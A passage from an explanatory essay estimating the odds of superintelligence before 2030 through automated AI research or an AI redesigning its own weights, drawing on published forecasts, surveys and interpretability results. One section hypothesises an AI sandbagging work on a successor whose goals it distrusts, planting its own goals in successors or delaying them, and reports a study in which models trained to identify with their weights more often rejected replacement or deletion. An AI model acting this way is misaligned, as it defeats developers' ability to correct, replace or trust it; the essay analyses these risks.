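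Training runs that take months prevent infinite growth in the same way, but progress could still be extraordinarily fast. For example, if four three-month rounds multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold in a year, even though the rounds never got shorter. Ord thinks this kind of explosion, with growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, is much more realistic.

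Self-editing might make each round of improvement much shorter, because it needs no training run. Among the possible feedback loops Ord describes, changing a scaffold can take seconds, better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. But he expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements if nothing else changes, since each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He also doubts that any loop can get arbitrarily short. A self-editing AI would probably have a minimum time per round too, though it might be days instead of months.

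Shorter rounds of improvement help only if each one achieves enough. A lab that trained four successors in a year, each four times as efficient as the last, would raise efficiency 256-fold. An AI that edited itself once a week would need to gain about 11% from every edit for a year to match that. Large changes would also take it longer, because a model's weights suit the architecture it was trained with, and a substantial redesign would usually mean retraining at least part of the network. Self-editing would therefore be fastest for small improvements and lose much of its speed advantage for the redesigns that might matter most.

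Reaching superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth, because it is presumably a finite distance away. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might start at today's pace, speed up as generation time falls, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, and finally level off. He also considers a simpler case in which AI makes research ten times as fast, with no further speedup, so each year brings a decade of progress. If that began at the start of 2029, a decade's worth of progress would arrive before 2030, without any change in the shape of the growth curve and without any AI modifying itself.

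Infinite growth in one measure might not produce superintelligence either. Suppose an AI makes fewer mistakes at some kind of task until it makes none. The average time between its failures is then infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. It could still be poor at everything the measure doesn't cover.

### What an AI would have to understand about its own weights

An AI that can modify itself won't necessarily become more capable. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* puts them at the bottom of a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Systems in the middle get better at a task but keep a fixed method, so they run into diminishing returns. The top level is for systems that improve their own ability to improve, and no deployed system had convincingly reached it as of July 2026.

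An AI workforce could read a model's weights quickly. Writing out a trillion weights at one token each would take a trillion tokens, or two million researcher-days at the half-million tokens a day that Chan and colleagues assume. Twenty million AIs could do that in about a tenth of a day. But each weight takes part in many different calculations, and any one ability depends on a great many weights, so a list of the weights would be of very little use for working out how to improve them.

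To enlarge its own working memory, in Lermen's example, an AI would first have to find the parts of its network that hold and retrieve information during a task. It would then have to predict how changing them would affect everything else that relied on them, because an edit that helped with long experiments might ruin its arithmetic. It would also need a better design, and Lermen points out that an AI might know its memory was inadequate without knowing how to improve it. When Yudkowsky cited the visible flaws in human thinking as evidence that better minds were within reach, Hanson had similarly objected that someone who can tell a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't necessarily know how to make a car.

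Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has made the most progress in finding the relevant parts. Researchers can trace some of the steps behind a model's answer and sometimes locate and change a single fact. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their method for tracing those steps gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, the analysis took a person several hours. Explaining one short answer is far easier than predicting how a change would affect every answer a model might give.

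Automated researchers could make interpretability advance much faster. The work suits them fairly well because they can test an explanation by changing part of a network and checking whether the model behaves as predicted. They might also avoid much of the problem by inventing an architecture that is easier to understand, as Lermen suggests. But somebody would have to train a model with that architecture before it could redesign itself, so the first AI to understand its own mind might well be a successor that other AIs built through ordinary research.

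Deliberate self-redesign therefore looks more like a possible result of very successful automated research than an alternative to it. An unexpected breakthrough in interpretability could make self-redesign possible first. Without one, self-redesign would have little time to contribute before 2030, because automated research would have to succeed and then work out how to do it.

### Which method would an AI choose?

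An AI with its own goals would have a reason to care how its successor was made, because the successor might not share those goals. Developers can't yet reliably give a model the goals they intend, and an AI training a successor would face the same difficulty. Lermen expects goals to drift from one generation to the next. Successors might also learn to cheat in the practice environments designed by their less capable predecessors, and so score highly without gaining the abilities the scores were meant to measure. An AI that understood how its own weights encoded its preferences might instead be able to improve its abilities without changing those preferences.

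Self-editing without that understanding would also be risky. Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to begin with haphazard changes that improved its abilities but might also alter its values. Once it became intelligent enough to guarantee that a change would preserve its values, they would stay fixed, whatever they had become by then. He wanted developers to build an AI that could make a billion changes to itself in a row without risking its original values.

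If an AI modified itself a billion times, with the same independent risk each time, a 99% chance of keeping the same goals throughout would require a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per change. For an AI that built a chain of 12 successors, the same 99% chance would allow a risk of about one in 1,200 per successor. But each successor would differ far more from its predecessor than an edited AI would from its earlier self, so the lower standard could be harder to meet.

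An AI that understood itself well enough to check its goals could check a copy's goals just as well, so it would probably still do better to edit a copy than itself. It could compare the edited copy with itself and discard the copy if the goals had changed. A faulty edit to itself might damage its ability to notice the fault or its wish to correct it.

The choice could also depend on what the AI regards as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained different versions of five open models to take "I" to mean either their exact weights, their goal, their preferences, their model family or the process currently running. The training conversations contained only statements about identity and expressed no wish to survive. Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve or reject various changes.

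The versions that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Those that identified with their preferences rejected a change to those preferences 24 points more often. The models were much more willing to be shut down if something they regarded as themselves would continue.

| What the model had learned to call "I" | Approved replacement by an identical copy | Approved replacement by an unrelated model |
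|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific (original models) | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |

Hao and Ho also report that when models trained to identify with something that can exist in several places at once were given control over a successor, they tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. An AI that identified with its goal might therefore accept either method, as long as the goal survived. An AI that identified with its exact weights would have reason to avoid both, because its training had taught it that changing those weights would create a different individual.

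The models made these choices in written scenarios, after being trained to hold a particular view of themselves, so the results are weak evidence of what a highly capable AI would do on its own. But fairly brief training changed the models' choices a great deal, which suggests that developers could influence which method an AI preferred, perhaps without meaning to.

Companies now decide which models to train, and an AI's preferences matter only if it can act on them. An AI that did much of the research would have more chances to do so. It could work less hard on a successor whose goals it distrusted, or try to give the successor its own goals. Ord warns that a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it. An AI that couldn't yet pass on its goals might prefer to delay building a successor, but waiting would protect it much less if a rival company was about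 to build something more capable without its help.

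## How likely is each route to produce superintelligence before 2030?

Automated research has perhaps a 20% chance of producing superintelligence by the end of 2029, and direct self-modification without automated research has about a 1% or 2% chance. Both figures are rough calculations based mostly on judgements rather than measurements. Many published forecasts sound more confident, but they often concern an earlier event, such as AI that can do AI research by itself. Several of the boldest also rely on the same METR finding from November, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

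### When AI might take over AI research

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark estimated a chance of at least 60% that an AI able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. He based this mainly on public test results. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. But on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AIs fine-tune small models, the best AIs still scored only 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers.

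Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to. He argues that most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. His forecast assumes throughout that AI gives ordinary help with research. It also requires far less than superintelligence, because a model could fulfil it by building a successor only slightly better than itself.

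Ryan Greenblatt was about half as confident, putting the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. He had raised this from about 15% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April, after seeing AI complete very large programming jobs when the results were easy to check. He called his estimates unstable. In a simple model by Kwa, which METR published in February, AI research reaches 99% automation in about 2032.

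All three forecasts predate 5 November, when METR published its findings on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate implies a factor of about 1.8, which is a good reason to raise Greenblatt's April figure.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

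The group's dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August the group adopted a new method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes. It starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one to get the gain, and assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers were working twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

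5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that puts the date at about May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, the date would be about November 2027. The estimates draw partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and people have badly misjudged their own speed-ups before. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, below the model's 70%, because he thought the model's forecast was overconfident.

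Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's relatively aggressive settings, the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied by November. The new forecasts use several methods, and the simpler ones mostly extend a recent trend.

| Method | Predicted date |
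|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence, since most of them use Anthropic's internal figures or METR's analysis of those figures. If the true acceleration is closer to METR's alternative figure of 1.4, several of these dates would move later together.

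The milestone is also slightly weaker than full automation. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would choose its AIs with no people over the world's best human researchers with no AI. People could still add something useful at that point, so the milestone is closer to parity than to supremacy in Cotra's terms.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report, since the companies had described much the same acceleration for months.

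### Forecasts of superintelligence itself

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. Such an AI would be much closer to superintelligence than an automated researcher is, although outperforming experts doesn't necessarily mean far exceeding them.

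Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, uses a similar standard. Earlier this year he thought it was probably most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. He expects the resulting automated research to produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

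Patel's argument rests partly on the idea that mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, so a proof that leads to no new concepts may be of limited interest to mathematicians. An AI that is good at solving well-defined problems but poor at inventing theories could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Patel mentions an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of the ideas behind it were already available.

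This is a good reason to expect automated research to work, but a weaker reason to expect it to produce an expert in every field, since most fields have no score that an AI can raise by trial and error.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, and Erdil at about 20%.

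Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software can keep accelerating research when the supply of chips and real-world data is roughly fixed. Erdil puts the chance of that at 10% to 20% over the next three years, a period that ends almost exactly at the end of 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expects the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly after that as research speeds up. Even Erdil's estimate is high for an event this extreme, and both agree that it would justify serious preparation.

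Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a higher estimate for an even earlier date. He sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier expectation that AI progress would speed up over years rather than all at once, because several years of gradual acceleration may already have passed.

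John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a later range in September, in a conversation with fellow researchers Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). According to a Chinese account of the conversation by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), he estimated that in three to four years AI will surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work that people can do on a computer. That range runs from September 2029 to September 2030, so less than a third of it falls before 2030.

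Schulman and the other two were more confident about a smaller step, and all found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. Asked what might prevent an explosion even by 2036, Schulman pointed out that each new model impresses people at first and then seems dull, and said this cycle might repeat more times than he expects. O'Neill thought progress might need an entirely new method that current AI couldn't discover.

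Some forecasters don't expect this kind of progress to produce superintelligence at all. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train models on large numbers of chips, but he expects this to make experiments much easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature. Lambert wrote in October and Naam in September, so neither had seen METR's findings. Those findings weaken Naam's claim that the loop is far too weak, but they have little bearing on Lambert's doubt because the index they are based on mostly covers well-specified tasks.

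Genewein and colleagues decline to give a date for superintelligence. They think more compute and better methods could together be equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in computing power by the end of the decade. But they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then.

### What groups of experts expect

Surveys of groups are a useful check on individual forecasts, which attract attention partly because they are extreme. In the best-known survey on this subject, METR's 2025 pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record at predicting world events, gave it 8%.

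Those answers now look too low. METR would not be surprised by a threefold acceleration at Anthropic today, and its central estimate is already twofold. But one company's progress on well-specified tasks isn't the same as progress across AI. The study's participants also estimated the chance of acceleration, not of superintelligence, which is harder to reach. Someone who gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance should have given superintelligence by the same date a considerably lower one.

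Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and spoke to the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research on its own, but they disagreed about how fast it would happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

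The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because Field and colleagues found 15 participants through papers and workshops on related subjects and the other ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. The interviews are better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of when superintelligence will arrive.

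Of the 20 study participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. A superintelligence could therefore exist by the end of 2029 without the public knowing.

### Counting back from the end of 2029

In the growth example by Chan and colleagues, research becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. To reach that speed before 2030, full automation would have to come by about the end of July 2028.

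That only just fits the extrapolation in which AI can do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Figures from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, allow a rough check of that extrapolation. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of a set of software tasks that would each take a person 12 hours. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is 5.4 doublings longer. To reach that by mid-2028, the task length AI can handle would have to double about every five months.

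From 2019 to 2025 the length of these tasks doubled about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach three-month projects in about April 2029, too late for the 17-month example. But progress in early 2026 was faster. In January Cotra had predicted that AI would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. If the length doubled every four months, AI would reach three-month projects around the end of 2027.

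The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. An AI that succeeds at half of long software tasks may also be unable to run a laboratory, because it might need people to choose the projects or identify which ones had failed. Full automation could therefore come well after an AI first completes a three-month project.

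Research at ten times today's pace at the end of 2029 isn't superintelligence either. By then, the 17-month example would have produced about as much software progress as 40 months at today's pace. If superintelligence requires more progress than that, full automation has to come sooner. The table gives the latest date full automation could arrive, given several amounts of required progress and assuming that research never exceeds ten times today's pace.

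| Software progress needed, at today's pace | Latest date if research takes 17 months to become ten times faster | Latest date if it becomes ten times faster at once |
|---|---|---|
| 40 months | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| 5 years | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 10 years | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| 20 years | November 2026 | December 2027 |

How much research speeds up at the moment of automation therefore matters more than exactly how far away superintelligence is. Clark's date of late 2028 would leave enough time for ten years of progress at today's pace if research immediately became ten times faster, but not enough for 40 months of progress if it sped up gradually. If superintelligence is 20 years away at today's pace, it is already too late for a gradual speed-up to produce it before 2030.

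Seventeen months is also near the fast end of the range. In the versions where extra researchers help less, reaching a tenfold pace takes 23 or 32 months, so full automation would have to come by January 2028 or April 2027, respectively. Few of the forecasts put it that early.

### Rough odds for automated research

Superintelligence will arrive before 2030 only if full automation comes in time, research then speeds up enough, and the resulting AI is good at nearly everything. The table gives a cautious and an optimistic probability for each step, then multiplies each set. The probabilities are illustrative, and each one assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

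| Step | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation by July 2028 | 30% | 75% |
| Enough acceleration afterwards | 40% | 80% |
| Ability broad enough for superintelligence | 40% | 80% |
| All three | 5% | 48% |

The cautious figure for automation is close to Greenblatt's from April. His was for a date five months after July 2028, which alone would make the July figure lower, but METR's report has since made early automation look more likely. The optimistic figure is based on Lifland and colleagues' view that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, with some extra time for people to become unnecessary.

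On acceleration, Davidson and Houlden earlier guessed that there was a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, which is halfway between the two figures. Davidson has since become somewhat more confident (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). METR's findings persuaded him that AI adds much more research labour than he had thought, but only slightly changed his view on whether that labour is useful without more chips.

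Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless when chips are scarce. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of chips would limit research to several times today's pace, and Anthropic's speed-up doesn't rule that out. At four times today's pace, 40 months of progress would take ten months, and ten years would take two and a half. Under such a limit, superintelligence could still arrive before 2030 if it is fairly close, but probably not otherwise. Davidson thinks that whether progress would keep accelerating "could still go either way".

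The figures for broad ability are the least well supported. Patel would presumably choose one near the top of the range, and Lambert one below the range. Today's models are so uneven that it is hard to give more than an 80% chance that their weakest abilities will catch up within about a year and a half.

Reaching 50% requires giving each of the three steps a probability of about 80% on average. That is demanding but not absurd, because the steps are related. If AI turns out to be better at research than expected, automation will come sooner and the acceleration that follows will probably be stronger. Treating the steps as independent therefore gives too low an answer. Multiplying the midpoints of the two columns gives 19%. If instead either the whole cautious column or the whole optimistic column is right, and both are equally likely, the average of their results gives 26%.

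The calculation leaves out some ways of succeeding. Full automation could come in early 2029 and bring a sudden tenfold jump, or a lab could get most of the way with people still doing part of the work. The calculation also leaves out deliberate slowdowns. A reasonable estimate before allowing for slowdowns is about one in four. That is a little above Erdil's figure and well below Kokotajlo's, though both figures are for a date one year earlier and for an AI that may not have to exceed the best experts by as much.

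### Rough odds for direct self-modification

None of these forecasts estimates the chance that an AI will redesign its own mind. Field and colleagues mention that future systems might "directly plan and program recursive improvements" instead of doing research as people do, but their definition of an intelligence explosion covers both routes. Clark, Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil all describe automated research. Without odds for self-modification, the best substitute is to ask what would have to happen before an AI could redesign itself.

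For self-modification to produce superintelligence before 2030 without automated research, somebody would have to make a breakthrough in interpretability within the next year or two that lets an AI predict what edits to its weights would do. Somebody would also have to give the AI access to its weights, or fail to prevent it. The edits would then have to produce large improvements in nearly every field.

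| Step | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| An AI understands and can edit its own weights by mid-2028, without automated research | 1% | 10% |
| Its edits speed up progress enough | 20% | 50% |
| Ability broad enough for superintelligence | 40% | 80% |
| All three | Under 0.1% | 4% |

The low figures come mostly from the first row. Even in the optimistic column, the assumed chance of a breakthrough is only one in ten, and no published result suggests that one is close. The second row allows for the possibility that the most useful edits would need retraining.

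Automated researchers are more likely than human researchers to discover how an AI could redesign itself. This would combine the two routes, but the schedule is already tight. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to understand a model's weights well enough for an AI to redesign itself. If interpretability sped up as much as the rest of AI research, an automated laboratory that worked ten times as fast from the start would need one year. If research were fully automated at the end of 2027, self-redesign could then begin at the end of 2028, leaving a year to use it. If research instead sped up gradually over 17 months, the laboratory would not finish until early 2030.

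Interpretability research could also speed up more than the rest of AI research. Suppose, then, that self-redesign contributes to between one in 20 and one in three of the cases where automated research reaches superintelligence before 2030. Multiplying the cautious total by the lower share and the optimistic total by the higher one gives a chance of about 0.2% to 16% that self-redesign helps produce superintelligence by then.

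Most of the chance of reaching superintelligence through self-modification is already part of the estimate for automated research. If AIs reach superintelligence by 2030 and redesign themselves along the way, ordinary research would usually have got them there anyway, though perhaps a few months later. Self-modification adds to the total only if automated research alone would have fallen short. In the optimistic column, there is a 15% chance that full automation comes in time but research doesn't speed up enough. If self-redesign made up the shortfall in one in ten of those cases, and broad ability followed 80% of the time, the total would rise by only about one percentage point.

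The mixed case would matter much more with a later deadline. An automated laboratory that had until 2035 could spend several years on interpretability, and might then use self-redesign to overcome a shortage of chips or slow training runs.

### What deliberate slowdowns could change

The most aggressive forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The dates the AI Futures Project has given since August assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Christiano's one-in-three estimate has a similar condition, and Kokotajlo says that a substantial slowdown could change his forecast. Developers may choose to go slower than these forecasts assume.

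Some of the same people are trying to slow the progress they forecast. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Smith says arguments over whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow or pause progress, are a large part of the current safety debate in San Francisco.

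Even a six-month pause could delay superintelligence past the end of 2029 because the schedule is so tight. If companies paused for that long before reaching full automation, they would have to be on course to reach it by January 2028 instead of July 2028 to still meet the deadline. A pause after full automation would cause less delay if the AIs had already made most of the progress.

The delay might also be shorter than the pause, because companies could keep buying chips after they stopped work on algorithms. If quarterly chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be about 1.6 times as large after six months, and research could resume at a faster pace. A pause that covered only some developers could be hard to maintain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts Chinese AI about four months behind the leading American models by one measure, though it suggests the true gap may be larger.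 American companies that paused for longer than the gap would risk losing their lead unless Chinese companies paused too.

If there is a one-in-four chance that a slowdown delays superintelligence past 2029, the estimate for automated research falls from 26% to about 20%, and the average for self-modification alone falls from about 2% to 1.5%.

However, a slowdown could affect the two routes differently. Companies might use the time to study how their models work, since they would want that knowledge before trusting AI to run research. Self-modification would still come later than in a race, but researchers might understand their models much better by the time research was fully automated. The slowdown would make superintelligence before 2030 less likely by either route, but it would make an AI that eventually became superintelligent more likely to be able to redesign itself.
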